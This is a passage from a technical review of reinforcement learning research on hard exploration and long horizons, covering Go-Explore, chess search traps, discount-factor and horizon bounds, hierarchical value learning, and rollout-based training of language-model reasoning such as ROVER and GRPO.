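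Ecoffet and colleagues also ran a version for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall that defines cells by the player's room and position. In Montezuma's Revenge, cells also include the level and the keys held. The table gives average scores for four of the eleven games on which they trained a final policy.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
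| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,954 | 102,571 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 95,756 | – |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −3,660 | – |

When given knowledge about the games, Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge and came close to the maximum score of 112,000 in Pitfall.

Step 4 uses random actions, as GORP does, and these were enough to find the next room as long as the agent started from the edge of what it had explored. GORP also extends a sequence of actions it has fixed, but it chooses those actions by comparing rewards, and a lock has none to compare. Go-Explore keeps a place because it is new, even if reaching it earned no reward. Keeping new places turns one long search into many short ones, much as the methodical learner did in the lock with the pit.

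The cells serve the same purpose as a small number of states in Kakade's bounds. A full Atari game has too many states to visit, so the agent needs a rule for treating some of them as the same. The difference between the last two columns shows how much a good rule helps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score rose 40-fold, although part of that gain came from better choices of which cell to revisit.

Go-Explore also solved a simulated robotics task in which an arm must pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. Two of the four shelves have latched doors. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames, and neither did a method that gives the agent a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore. The policies trained from Go-Explore's demonstrations succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

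In these experiments, Go-Explore depended on restoring a saved state, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version that instead learns a policy for returning to a cell.

### Search traps in chess

In two-player games, a single careless move can lose to a short forced sequence that random play rarely finds. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls the position after such a move a search trap. The trap's level is the number of turns the opponent's forced win takes. A full search of k + 1 turns, counting the bad move, is enough to detect a trap of level k.

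The study compared two search methods, minimax and UCT. Minimax examines every move and reply to a fixed depth and assumes that both players choose their best option. UCT, a sampling method used in the first strong Go programs, repeatedly plays through the game tree, spends more time on moves that have scored well, and values a position by its average result. The original version evaluates new positions by playing random moves until the game ends.

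UCT can miss a trap because it averages over random rollouts, which rarely find the winning sequence that the opponent can play, much as random guesses rarely open a combination lock. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves twice. If only one move in thirty keeps the forced win each time, random replies find it on average once in 900 attempts. In a level-5 trap, where the opponent moves three times, they find it once in 27,000.

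Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT as much search effort as minimax needed to find each trap. A value of −1 means a certain loss, so every value in the last column should be −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT rates a lost position almost the same as its best option. Each row comes from a single chess position, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. In a further test, UCT started inside the trap with ten times minimax's effort. It identified the level-3 loss, but its value for the level-5 position stayed above −0.15, and it found the level-7 loss in only some runs. With the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95 per cent of its time at depths beyond the forced win.

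Such traps also occur in ordinary positions. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, about 12 per cent of the positions after 47 turns contained a trap of level 5 or less. At that rate, a player would face about five traps in forty moves. A few dangerous decisions are therefore enough to make a shallow or careless evaluation fail over a whole game.

Ramanujan and colleagues argue that Go is different because players win by accumulating territory, so a game rarely ends abruptly on one line of play and much later on a neighbouring one. They didn't measure how often traps occur in Go. Ramanujan and Selman report in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* that both methods do well in Mancala, a board game of moving seeds between pits.

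Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used another measure of how unforgiving chess is. For positions in which the player to move has the advantage, they calculated the share of alternative moves that lose it. This share was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled. However, they relied on the sign of a chess program's evaluation and ignored draws, so a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as losing. This probably makes chess look more unforgiving than it is.

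They also built artificial games in which every mistake is decisive and proved that UCT can choose worse moves the longer it searches, even with a perfect evaluation of each position. The proof requires UCT to explore far more widely than it would with normal settings, but they found the same effect in experiments on a range of these games.

H applies to a single agent, so the chess results don't measure it. They are evidence against averaging crude evaluations, but not against sampling in general. AlphaZero combined a related tree search with a trained evaluation and played chess at a very high level. The chess results are also evidence that short, decisive sequences occur outside artificial locks, in a game that nobody designed to defeat random rollouts.

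### How often such tasks arise

Only a minority of Atari games pose severe exploration problems. Ecoffet and colleagues focused on eleven games that researchers considered hard to explore or in which the best algorithms still scored below humans. They judged that existing algorithms could handle the other 44 of their 55 games. One of the eleven is Freeway, even though an earlier algorithm had reached the same score there as Go-Explore.

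If combination locks were common, a method that rewards agents for visiting unfamiliar states should beat plain PPO in most games. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO with the best-known such method, random network distillation, across 57 Atari games. Random network distillation helped in a few hard games but did not consistently beat PPO.

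Their own method gives the agent a different random reward function in each episode, so it heads for different places. It beat PPO in most games, which suggests many games benefit from somewhat more varied exploration. But it did not do well in Montezuma's Revenge, even with five times the usual training. Mild exploration problems may therefore be common and real locks rare, and a method that helps with mild problems doesn't necessarily solve locks.

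Misleading values are more common than locks. Random-policy values rank actions wrongly in at least one state in 51 of the 155 benchmark tasks, and the longer Atari tasks are overrepresented among them. As with the chess traps, a long task can contain one such state even if most of its decisions are easy. The return lost by choosing wrongly then matters more than the number of such states, and the count of 51 tasks doesn't measure that loss.

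None of these counts comes from a representative sample of the tasks people want solved. Commercial games have to keep human players interested, so most of them reward progress often. Researchers also tend to keep benchmarks on which algorithms can make progress. A perfect lock, in which every partial attempt looks equally bad, is probably rare unless someone makes it on purpose, as with a password. Rewards that come only at the end are much more common, because it is easier to check that a robot arm has put a cup in a cupboard than to score every movement along the way.

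Engineers usually deal with combination locks before training starts by adding intermediate rewards, supplying demonstrations or, as Ecoffet and colleagues note for grasping tasks, restricting the robot's range of motion so that it succeeds by chance more often. When Ecoffet's team left all nine joints of their simulated arm free and kept the single reward, PPO never found it. Locks are therefore rare in benchmarks partly because people have already shortened the search.

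## The view that long horizons are costly to learn

An agent that compares only its next few actions still has to estimate everything that follows them, and on this view that estimate makes long tasks hard to learn. Errors in a learned model or value function build up over the steps it covers, so an agent may do better if it ignores the distant future or splits the task into shorter pieces. This difficulty differs from that of combination locks, where the agent never finds the reward. In this case the agent may have seen the reward many times but still struggle to work out how much an action taken a thousand steps earlier contributed to it.

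### Planning with an inaccurate model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates a task's transitions from limited data and then computes the best policy for its estimated model. A true discount factor, γ_true, determines how good the policy really is, but the agent may plan with a lower factor, γ. Researchers often do this to save computation and expect to lose some reward. Jiang and colleagues found that with an inaccurate model, the lower factor can increase the reward. (Their "effective planning horizon" is the discount horizon that works best for a given model, not H.)

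Their explanation is overfitting. With the states, actions and rewards fixed, they count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy, barring ties. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set, because a policy that is optimal at a low γ is also optimal at a higher γ in a slowed-down version of the task, where each action sometimes leaves the state unchanged. Near γ = 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024. A larger set makes it more likely that some policy looks best only because of errors in the model.

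The planning loss is the largest shortfall, over all starting states, between the policy the agent finds and the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max · [1/(1 − γ_true) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √[ln(2 · S · A · |Π_γ|/δ) / 2n].

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, n is the number of samples for each state and action, and |Π_γ| is the number of potentially optimal policies.

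The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It is proportional to the difference between the two discount horizons and falls to zero when γ reaches γ_true. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a longer horizon has larger total rewards and therefore larger sampling errors. The other arises because errors add up from one planned step to the next. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best γ rises with n. If γ_true is 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the first term from 90 · R_max to zero but multiplies the second by at least 100.

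The bound is pessimistic, since no policy can lose more than 100 · R_max in that example. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that in small random tasks the bound favours an intermediate γ only when n is between about 50,000 and 900,000. When they repeated Jiang and colleagues' experiments, however, an intermediate γ worked best with 500 recorded transitions or fewer. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overestimates the amount of data at which it appears.

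In Jiang and colleagues' 1,000 random ten-state tasks, γ_true was 0.99, but the best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a discount horizon of less than three steps. These tasks favour short horizons because each action leads to one of five random states, so its effects soon fade. A second experiment used an accurate simulator of RockSample, a planning benchmark with episodes of several hundred steps, but limited the number of simulated trajectories. An intermediate search depth again did best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories grew from 5,000 to 100,000.

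Arumugam and colleagues also left the discount factor unchanged and had the agent plan as if it would take some of its later actions at random. The results nearly mirrored those for γ. An intermediate amount of randomness earned the most reward, and the best amount fell as the model improved. If all later actions are random, the equation that defines these plans gives exactly the random-policy value. Assuming some random play can therefore protect an agent from errors in its model, whether or not it also reduces search.

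Prior knowledge lengthens the useful horizon. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks. When they mixed the true average of the tasks' transition probabilities into the agent's model, the loss fell and the best discount factor rose, even with only five samples per state and action.

### The discount factor a task needs

Even with a perfect model, an agent may not need the full discount horizon. Every task with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell discount factor, a threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.4 now, or enter a corridor where its actions make no difference and collect a reward of 1 after ten steps. The corridor is better if γ^10 is above 0.4, so the threshold is about 0.91, which gives a discount horizon of about 11 steps. For a hundred-step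 corridor, the threshold is about 0.991 and the discount horizon is about 110 steps.

This threshold can differ widely from Laidlaw and colleagues' measure, H, although Lefebvre and Durand write that the two closely resemble each other. In the corridor, a single random rollout of each action returns 0.4 for the first and 1 for the second, so H is 1 however long the corridor is.

The difference can also go the other way. Suppose an agent first chooses among three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to d further steps, at each of which one of three actions gives 3 and the others give nothing. Actions B and C give nothing but lead to d steps at which every action gives 3. Under optimal play, A returns one point more than B or C, and an agent with γ = 0 plays perfectly because the action with the highest immediate reward is always optimal. If play after the first action is random,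 A has an expected return of only 1 + d, while B and C return 3d. The required depth k is d + 1, the length of the whole task.

In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari bound the loss from planning below the threshold using properties of the task, including how much the choice of action can influence which state comes next. If the action has no influence on the next state, the agent can safely consider only the immediate reward. As Lefebvre and Durand point out, this influence is often as large as it can be in deterministic tasks, so the bound is of little help for benchmarks like the 155 tasks.

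Lefebvre and Durand studied tasks in which the agent can't tell some states apart. In 10,000 random ten-state tasks, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states into one observation, and γ = 0 was enough once all states looked the same. They also trained PPO on CartPole with five discount factors. The largest (0.98) did best with exact sensors, a smaller one could do better with slight sensor noise, and none worked with heavy noise. One simple control task is weak evidence for their advice to take short horizons more seriously in practice.

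### Horizon-free bounds

The bounds above grow quickly with the horizon, but this may be due to the algorithms and proofs rather than the inherent difficulty of long tasks. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal posed the question as an open problem. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they scaled the rewards so that the total per episode is at most 1, and counted episodes instead of steps. All known guarantees grew at least linearly with T, but no known lower bound grew with T. They conjectured that linear growth was unavoidable.

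Wang, Du and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one, and the number of episodes it needs grows polynomially with S, A and 1/ε but only as a power of log T.

Without the cap on total reward, each step can earn up to 1 and the total can reach T. Finding a policy within ε of the best total is then like finding one within ε/T under the cap. The number of episodes needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the permitted error, so removing the cap multiplies that number by T², or a million for a thousand-step task. The cap still allows a single reward of 1 at the last step, so the result covers sparse rewards.

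Wang and colleagues first draw up a finite list of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every possible task with the given states and actions. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes depends only on its logarithm. The algorithm then estimates the value of each policy from complete episodes, which it assembles from recorded transitions where it can:

1. Start in the first state and look up the action that the policy takes there.
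2. Take the oldest recorded outcome of that action in that state that this episode has not yet used.
3. Repeat from the resulting state until the episode ends.
4. If the records run out too often for a policy, play a real episode with it and add the new transitions to the records.

Step 4 is where the algorithm explores strategically, because the records run out only for policies that visit some state and action more often than earlier policies did. Almost all earlier algorithms worked backwards through the task, basing each state's value on the estimated value of the next state. Wang and colleagues identify this as the main barrier to logarithmic growth and avoid it by evaluating whole episodes.

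The algorithm is not practical. With ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds a billion episodes, and the algorithm has to evaluate every policy on the list. But lengthening the same task from 100 steps to 10,000 raises the bound only about sixfold. Zhang, Ji and Du followed in 2021 with what they call "a near-optimal algorithm escaping the curse of horizon", which *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites.

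These results are of limited use for understanding long tasks in general, because the number of states often grows with the length of the task. A T-step combination lock has at least T states, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is also polynomial in T. Wang and colleagues' result is most informative about long tasks that revisit the same states.

### Error accumulation in value learning

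In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long horizon makes learning harder for neural networks trained on recorded data. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. In each, the agent must reach a given goal in as few steps as possible. They generated up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They also gave the agents exact state information and removed goals that would require extrapolation, so that neither vision nor missing data could explain a failure.

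None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects. Making the network up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but was not enough. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to the horizon, which they argue causes separate problems for learning values and for learning a policy.

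The problem with values comes from bootstrapping, which means using one estimate in the training target for another. In one-step learning, the target for a situation is the next reward plus the current estimate for the next situation, so an error in that estimate passes back to the situation before it. With n-step returns, the target is the sum of the next n recorded rewards plus the estimate for the situation n steps later, so errors can pass along n times fewer links.

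Park and colleagues compared one-step DQN with a 64-step version in a combination lock where a wrong action returns the agent to the start. The data covered all the states evenly, so the agent didn't have to find the way through by chance. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version got worse faster. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true ones, and the errors were largest in the states farthest from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

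Even when the values are perfect, the policy can be hard to learn. The right action for a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze, which is a complicated function for a network to learn. A hierarchy divides the task between one policy that chooses a subgoal and another that chooses the actions that lead to it.

| Method | Shorter chain of value estimates | Hierarchical policy | Result |
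|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method (SAC+BC) | No | No | Fails on the eight cubes |
| The same with n-step returns | Yes | No | Much better on many tasks |
| Hierarchical imitation | No | Yes | Better than plain imitation, but on a different set of tasks |
| SHARSA | Yes | Yes | Some success on all four tasks |

SHARSA, which Park and colleagues designed for the study, was the only method with more than trivial success on all four tasks, counting a variant with a second round of selection. No method mastered all four. Park and colleagues add that two levels of hierarchy reduce the accumulation of error but do not eliminate it, and that n-step returns assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

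SHARSA fits the effective-horizon view surprisingly well. It estimates the values of the behaviour that produced the data, samples several subgoals and pursues the one with the highest value. This is one step of lookahead on a fixed policy's values, with subgoals in place of actions. That policy was far from expert, since the scripts that generated the data moved random cubes, pressed random buttons and wandered around the maze.

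### Results from 2026

Learning from distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching near ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies on recorded behaviour by treating a state reached later in the recording as the goal. In the test, a perfect planner supplied a series of nearby subgoals. Imitation policies still did much worse when they had been trained on distant goals. Performance dropped less for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

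Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how little a distant goal reveals about the next action. A robot can put three objects in place in six different orders. If all six are equally common in the data, the final arrangement doesn't show which object to move first, but a goal a few seconds away does. They prove that the information a goal gives about the next action never increases as the goal moves further into the future. A policy trained on distant goals may therefore learn to make little use of any goal. In support of this, mixing in unrelated goals made every method worse. Copying a short-range policy's sensitivity to its inputs into a long-range one improved performance across 16 environments.

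Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict how many steps they will take to reach a goal, using recorded trajectories instead of bootstrapped values. In 1,000-step episodes of long locomotion tasks, their agents spent 2 to 8 times as long at the goal as agents trained with contrastive reinforcement learning, the best earlier method. The two methods performed equally well on manipulation tasks of the same length. The new method, however, explicitly trains agents to stay at the goal. Contrastive learning doesn't bootstrap either, so the comparison shows that long tasks are also difficult for reasons other than bootstrapping.

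A shorter discount horizon can help even when the agent's objective stays the same. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) trained four networks at the same time, with discount horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the next, and only the 100-step network chooses actions. The short-horizon networks have steadier targets, because a change in an estimate 32 steps ahead affects the target 21 times less at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99.

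The method did better than a single network on 40 of 57 Atari games. The average final score, where 1 is human level, rose from 0.93 to 1.06. A single network with as many parameters as the method's four networks combined did much worse than the method, so size doesn't explain the gain. When all four networks used γ = 0.99, the average was about 1.00, which suggests that the shorter horizons accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

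### Bootstrapped estimates and complete rollouts

Park and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, for whom the length of a task matters little if H is small. Differences in how the learners estimate values explain much of this conflict. GORP averages the results of complete rollouts and never bases one estimate on another, so errors can't accumulate from step to step, however long the episode is. But its estimates are noisier, and the gap term in the bound on H measures this noise. One-step DQN has less noise in each target, but it bases each estimate on the estimate for the next step, so errors can accumulate over the length of the task.

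In the hundred-step corridor, H is 1 and two rollouts are enough to choose correctly. Suppose a one-step learner's estimates are 0.01 too low at each step. The errors add up to about 1 at the entrance, so the corridor appears to be worth nothing and the agent takes the 0.4 reward instead. A small H therefore doesn't guarantee that a task is easy for every learner.

SQIRL falls between the two because it bootstraps only k − 1 times in addition to fitting complete rollouts. In its experiments, it used at most four bootstrapped steps, even in tasks of 200 steps. Shallow lookahead here limits accumulated error and also reduces the search needed.

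DQN is harder to reconcile with this account because it bootstraps, yet ranking the deterministic tasks by the bound on H matched their ranking by DQN's training time fairly well. But those tasks lasted at most 200 steps, while Park and colleagues' shortest lock had 256 states. PPO and DQN also did much worse in MiniGrid without discounting, as one would expect if long horizons are hard to learn. Neither Park's group nor Laidlaw's tested one-step learning on tasks with a known, small H and thousands of steps, where the two views imply different results.

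The two groups' agents also differed in whether they could collect new data. GORP can play another episode whenever an estimate is too noisy, which takes up to T steps. Park and colleagues' agents had only recordings, in which the behaviour after a promising action may have had nothing to do with the goal. Without new rollouts, an agent has to combine separate recordings to estimate values, usually by bootstrapping.

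## Valuing a language model's reasoning steps by rollouts

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, every token it writes is an action. A solution may take thousands of steps, each with tens of thousands of possible tokens, and the only reward usually comes when a program checks the final answer. If rollouts can still show which next step is good, short lookahead is useful far beyond video games. Otherwise, written reasoning is a combination-lock problem, and the results from Atari and grid puzzles don't carry over to it.

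Text has an advantage over most of the earlier tasks because a program can return to any point in a solution by keeping only the text before it. This works because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. From that point, the program can have the model finish the solution many times and count the successes, much as a backgammon program does, without basing one estimate on another.

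### The theorem behind ROVER

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that one step of lookahead is enough in principle. They consider tasks with a limited number of steps and no randomness, where the states form a tree because different action sequences never lead to the same state. The only reward comes at the end and is R for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their Theorem 3.1 states that an agent plays optimally in such a task if it always takes an action with the highest random-policy value.

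An action's random-policy value is R times the probability that random play after it ends in a correct answer. Every possible continuation has a nonzero probability under random play, so the value is positive if at least one continuation ends in a correct answer, and zero otherwise.

1. If a correct answer exists, at least one first action has a positive value. The action with the highest value is therefore positive too, and keeps a correct answer within reach.
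2. The same is true in the next state, and in every state after that.
3. At the last step, a positive value means that the action itself completes a correct answer, so the agent earns R.

If no correct answer exists, every policy earns zero and the theorem holds trivially.

The proof requires only that a positive value means some continuation succeeds. The relative size of positive values doesn't matter, so an agent that took any action with a positive value, even the lowest positive value, would also succeed.

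The argument does not require a tree. If two routes lead to the same state, a positive value there still means that some continuation succeeds, as long as the state includes the number of steps left, so that the agent can't loop. Laidlaw et al. had already proved that k = 1 suffices for tasks with a single reward for reaching a goal, including grids where many routes lead to the same square. He et al. describe the earlier evidence for random-policy values as mainly empirical, which understates Laidlaw et al.'s proof.

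The tree does matter for the related problem of training an agent to produce many different solutions, each with a probability proportional to its reward. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with suitably rescaled rewards, an agent can do this in any tree by using the values of a random policy, but in other graphs only under extra conditions.

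The theorem can fail without its other assumptions. The earlier three-action trap is a counterexample with graded rewards, and random transitions cause a similar failure. Suppose one action succeeds immediately 10 per cent of the time, and another leads 90 per cent of the time to a choice among 100 actions, one of which succeeds. Under random play, their values are 0.1 and 0.009, but an agent that chooses well afterwards succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the second. He and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail when a model uses tools or receives feedback along the way.

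In the later conference version, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to rewards for intermediate steps. They assume, among other things, that every step that keeps a correct answer within reach has a higher reward than every step that doesn't. Under this assumption, an agent can take the step with the highest immediate reward and doesn't need random-policy values.

### What the theorem leaves out

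The theorem assumes exact values and does not specify how many rollouts are needed to estimate them. He and colleagues illustrate it with a toy task in which the agent writes three letters, each A, B, C or D, and four of the 64 possible strings are correct. Random play succeeds once in 16 attempts on average, so the values are easy to estimate.

With a real vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, random play produces an answer that requires ten particular tokens in a row about once in 10^47 attempts. As with any lock, k is 1 but H is large. The mathematics experiments below allowed training responses of up to 8,192 tokens for the two larger models, and eventually about twice as many for the smallest.

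The proof holds for any rollout policy that gives every action a positive probability. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so rollouts from a pre-trained model satisfy the theorem's condition as well as random tokens do. The choice between them affects only the number of rollouts needed.

### How ROVER works in practice

He and colleagues' practical algorithm, ROVER (Random Policy Valuation for Diverse Reasoning), starts from a pre-trained model and never writes uniformly random tokens. It repeats four steps:

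1. Have the current model write several responses to each problem (eight in the mathematics experiments). Score each response 1 or 0, and subtract the group's average score.
2. Define the value Q of a token in a given context as ρ · (log π_new − log π_old). Here π_old is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote the responses, π_new is the probability it gives now, and ρ is a constant, normally 1.
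3. For each token in a response, set a target equal to the response's adjusted score plus the average Q of all the tokens in the vocabulary that could come next.
4. Change the model's weights so that each token's Q moves closer to its target.

Only the average in step 3 treats all tokens as equally likely, as random play would. The scores come from the model's own responses, so they don't measure how often random play succeeds. ROVER also differs from the theorem by adding the score at every token, instead of using a single reward at the end, and by resetting π_old in every round, instead of evaluating one fixed policy.

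In its first update after each round of sampling, ROVER is almost the same as GRPO, which also scores each response relative to its group. The old and new probabilities are still equal, so every Q is zero, and the update just makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely. He and colleagues show that for small updates the two methods differ only in the averaging term and in how they scale the scores.

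When He and colleagues removed the averaging term, however, the model's responses became shorter and less varied, and its chance of solving a problem within many attempts dropped sharply. ROVER's success is therefore evidence that this term helps, but not that rollouts with random tokens are useful.

### Results on competition mathematics

He and colleagues tested ROVER on problems from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). They report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives the average pass@1 over the three contests, in per cent. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and REINFORCE++ is a related method that also omits PPO's second network.

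| Training method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| PPO | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| DAPO | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| ROVER | 11.1 | 22.6 |

The gains reported in the paper's abstract, 8.2 points in pass@1 and 16.8 points in pass@256, are for the larger model. With that model, ROVER solved 72.0 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 55.2 per cent for the best of the other methods. On the smaller model, ROVER led by only 1.5 points in pass@1.

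The gain was smaller still on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. ROVER reached 42.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 41.6 per cent for another model trained on the same problems. ProRLv2, which used over three times as many problems and about 17 times as much computing time, reached 52.6 per cent.

The 2026 version by He and colleagues adds a test in which a model answers questions using a search engine. ROVER averaged 36.0 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 34.2 per cent for GRPO. No independent replication or published criticism of ROVER seems to have appeared by October 2026, so it remains unclear why the 8-billion-parameter model gained so much more than the other two.

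### How pre-training shortens the effective horizon

These results suggest a reply to the objection that written reasoning is a lock. Pre-training replaces random play with a policy that often succeeds, which can greatly shorten the effective horizon without shortening the response. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the effective horizon shorten in the same way when they replaced random play with pretrained networks in Atari and Procgen.

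Suppose a model has solved part of a problem and there are two possible next steps. One is a dead end, and from the other the model completes a correct solution with probability p. We can distinguish the two steps by rollouts only if at least one of the m rollouts from the good step succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m.

| How often a continuation succeeds | Rollouts for a 50% chance of a success | Rollouts for a 95% chance | Chance of a success in a group of eight |
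|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | about 3,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10^9 | 693 million | 3 billion | 8 in a billion |

The comparison takes little compute in the first case and a large but feasible amount in the second. In the third, if each continuation takes 1,000 tokens, just a 50% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 700 billion tokens.

The last column applies this to training with groups of eight responses. If no response in a group succeeds, every score equals the group average, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO or ROVER. At a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens in over 99 per cent of groups. Both methods therefore need a base model that already solves a fair share of the training problems.

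Comparing H across tasks is misleading when the number of actions differs this much. With 50,000 possible tokens and k = 1, H is about 1.2 for 7 rollouts per action, 1.6 for 693, and 2.9 for 693 million. Each additional unit of H multiplies the number of rollouts by 50,000, so small differences in H can mean large differences in computation. Even one rollout for every possible next token would take 50,000 rollouts per position, so a practical method also has to let the model propose a few candidate steps. Pre-training helps the model both to propose these candidates and to finish the solution from each one.

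In a task without randomness, a single successful rollout is a complete, correct solution. Someone who has one problem to solve and a reliable checker can stop there, without estimating step values. Step values are useful mainly in training, where the goal is to improve the model on new problems.

### Coverage by the base model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical account of this dependence on the base model. They define the best policy as the one that earns the most reward after a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of

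π_best(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a good one.

Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simplified model, comparable to a network in which training changes only the last layer. With rewards between 0 and 1, a learner must either have at least an eighth as many responses scored as there are possible responses, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

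C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2).

Here C is the limit on the coverage coefficient and d is the number of adjustable weights. The second quantity appears because a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model, which limits the size of the coverage coefficient. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. The learner can either search blindly through settings of the weights, which takes time exponential in d, or keep sampling from the base model until the good response appears.

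Foster and colleagues' algorithm can need far fewer scores than samples, because it uses scores only for responses that differ enough from earlier ones to be informative. The number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient, but the number of scores doesn't. This saves work when a human expert has to grade each proof, but a success rate of one in 10^9 still requires an unmanageable number of samples.

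Searching step by step does not reduce the number of rollouts a model needs if it evaluates each step by rollouts alone. Suppose a solution needs three unusual ideas, and the model has each of them once in 1,000 attempts. Even after the right first idea, it completes the solution only once in a million attempts, so it needs about 693,000 rollouts for a 50% chance of seeing a success. Testing a thousand candidate first ideas this way takes 693 million rollouts, the same number as sampling complete solutions.

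Foster and colleagues show that searching step by step can still help under stronger assumptions, including that the best policy has the same simple form at every token. The amount of search needed then depends on coverage of single tokens or steps rather than whole responses, which would reduce the coefficient in the example from about 10^9 to about 1,000. The size of the reduction depends on how much the learner can infer about one partial solution from its experience with others, which is nothing in a perfect lock.

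### Values for single steps

GRPO already uses rollouts to estimate the value of a model's position, but only at the start of the response. As *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO then gives every token in a response the same credit, whether it was part of the key idea or of the mistake that made the answer wrong.

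Rollouts from the middle of a response can separate helpful steps from harmful ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time from the start, 40 per cent of the time after a certain first step, and never after the second step. The first step then earns a credit of 30 percentage points and the second a loss of 40, even though the response as a whole failed. VinePPO, a 2024 method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates these values by having the model finish its solution several times from intermediate points.

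Valuing steps by rollouts takes a lot of compute and is imprecise. With eight continuations per step, a 20-step response needs 160. At a true success rate of 40 per cent, the average of eight continuations is typically off by about 17 points. That is accurate enough to recognise most dead ends, but not to tell a step with a 40 per cent success rate from one with 45 per cent.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* proposes an estimate that takes less compute, based on the model's internal states. Training would be biased if the estimate used to judge a response depended on that response, so the method calculates the estimate from a second, independent response to the same prompt.

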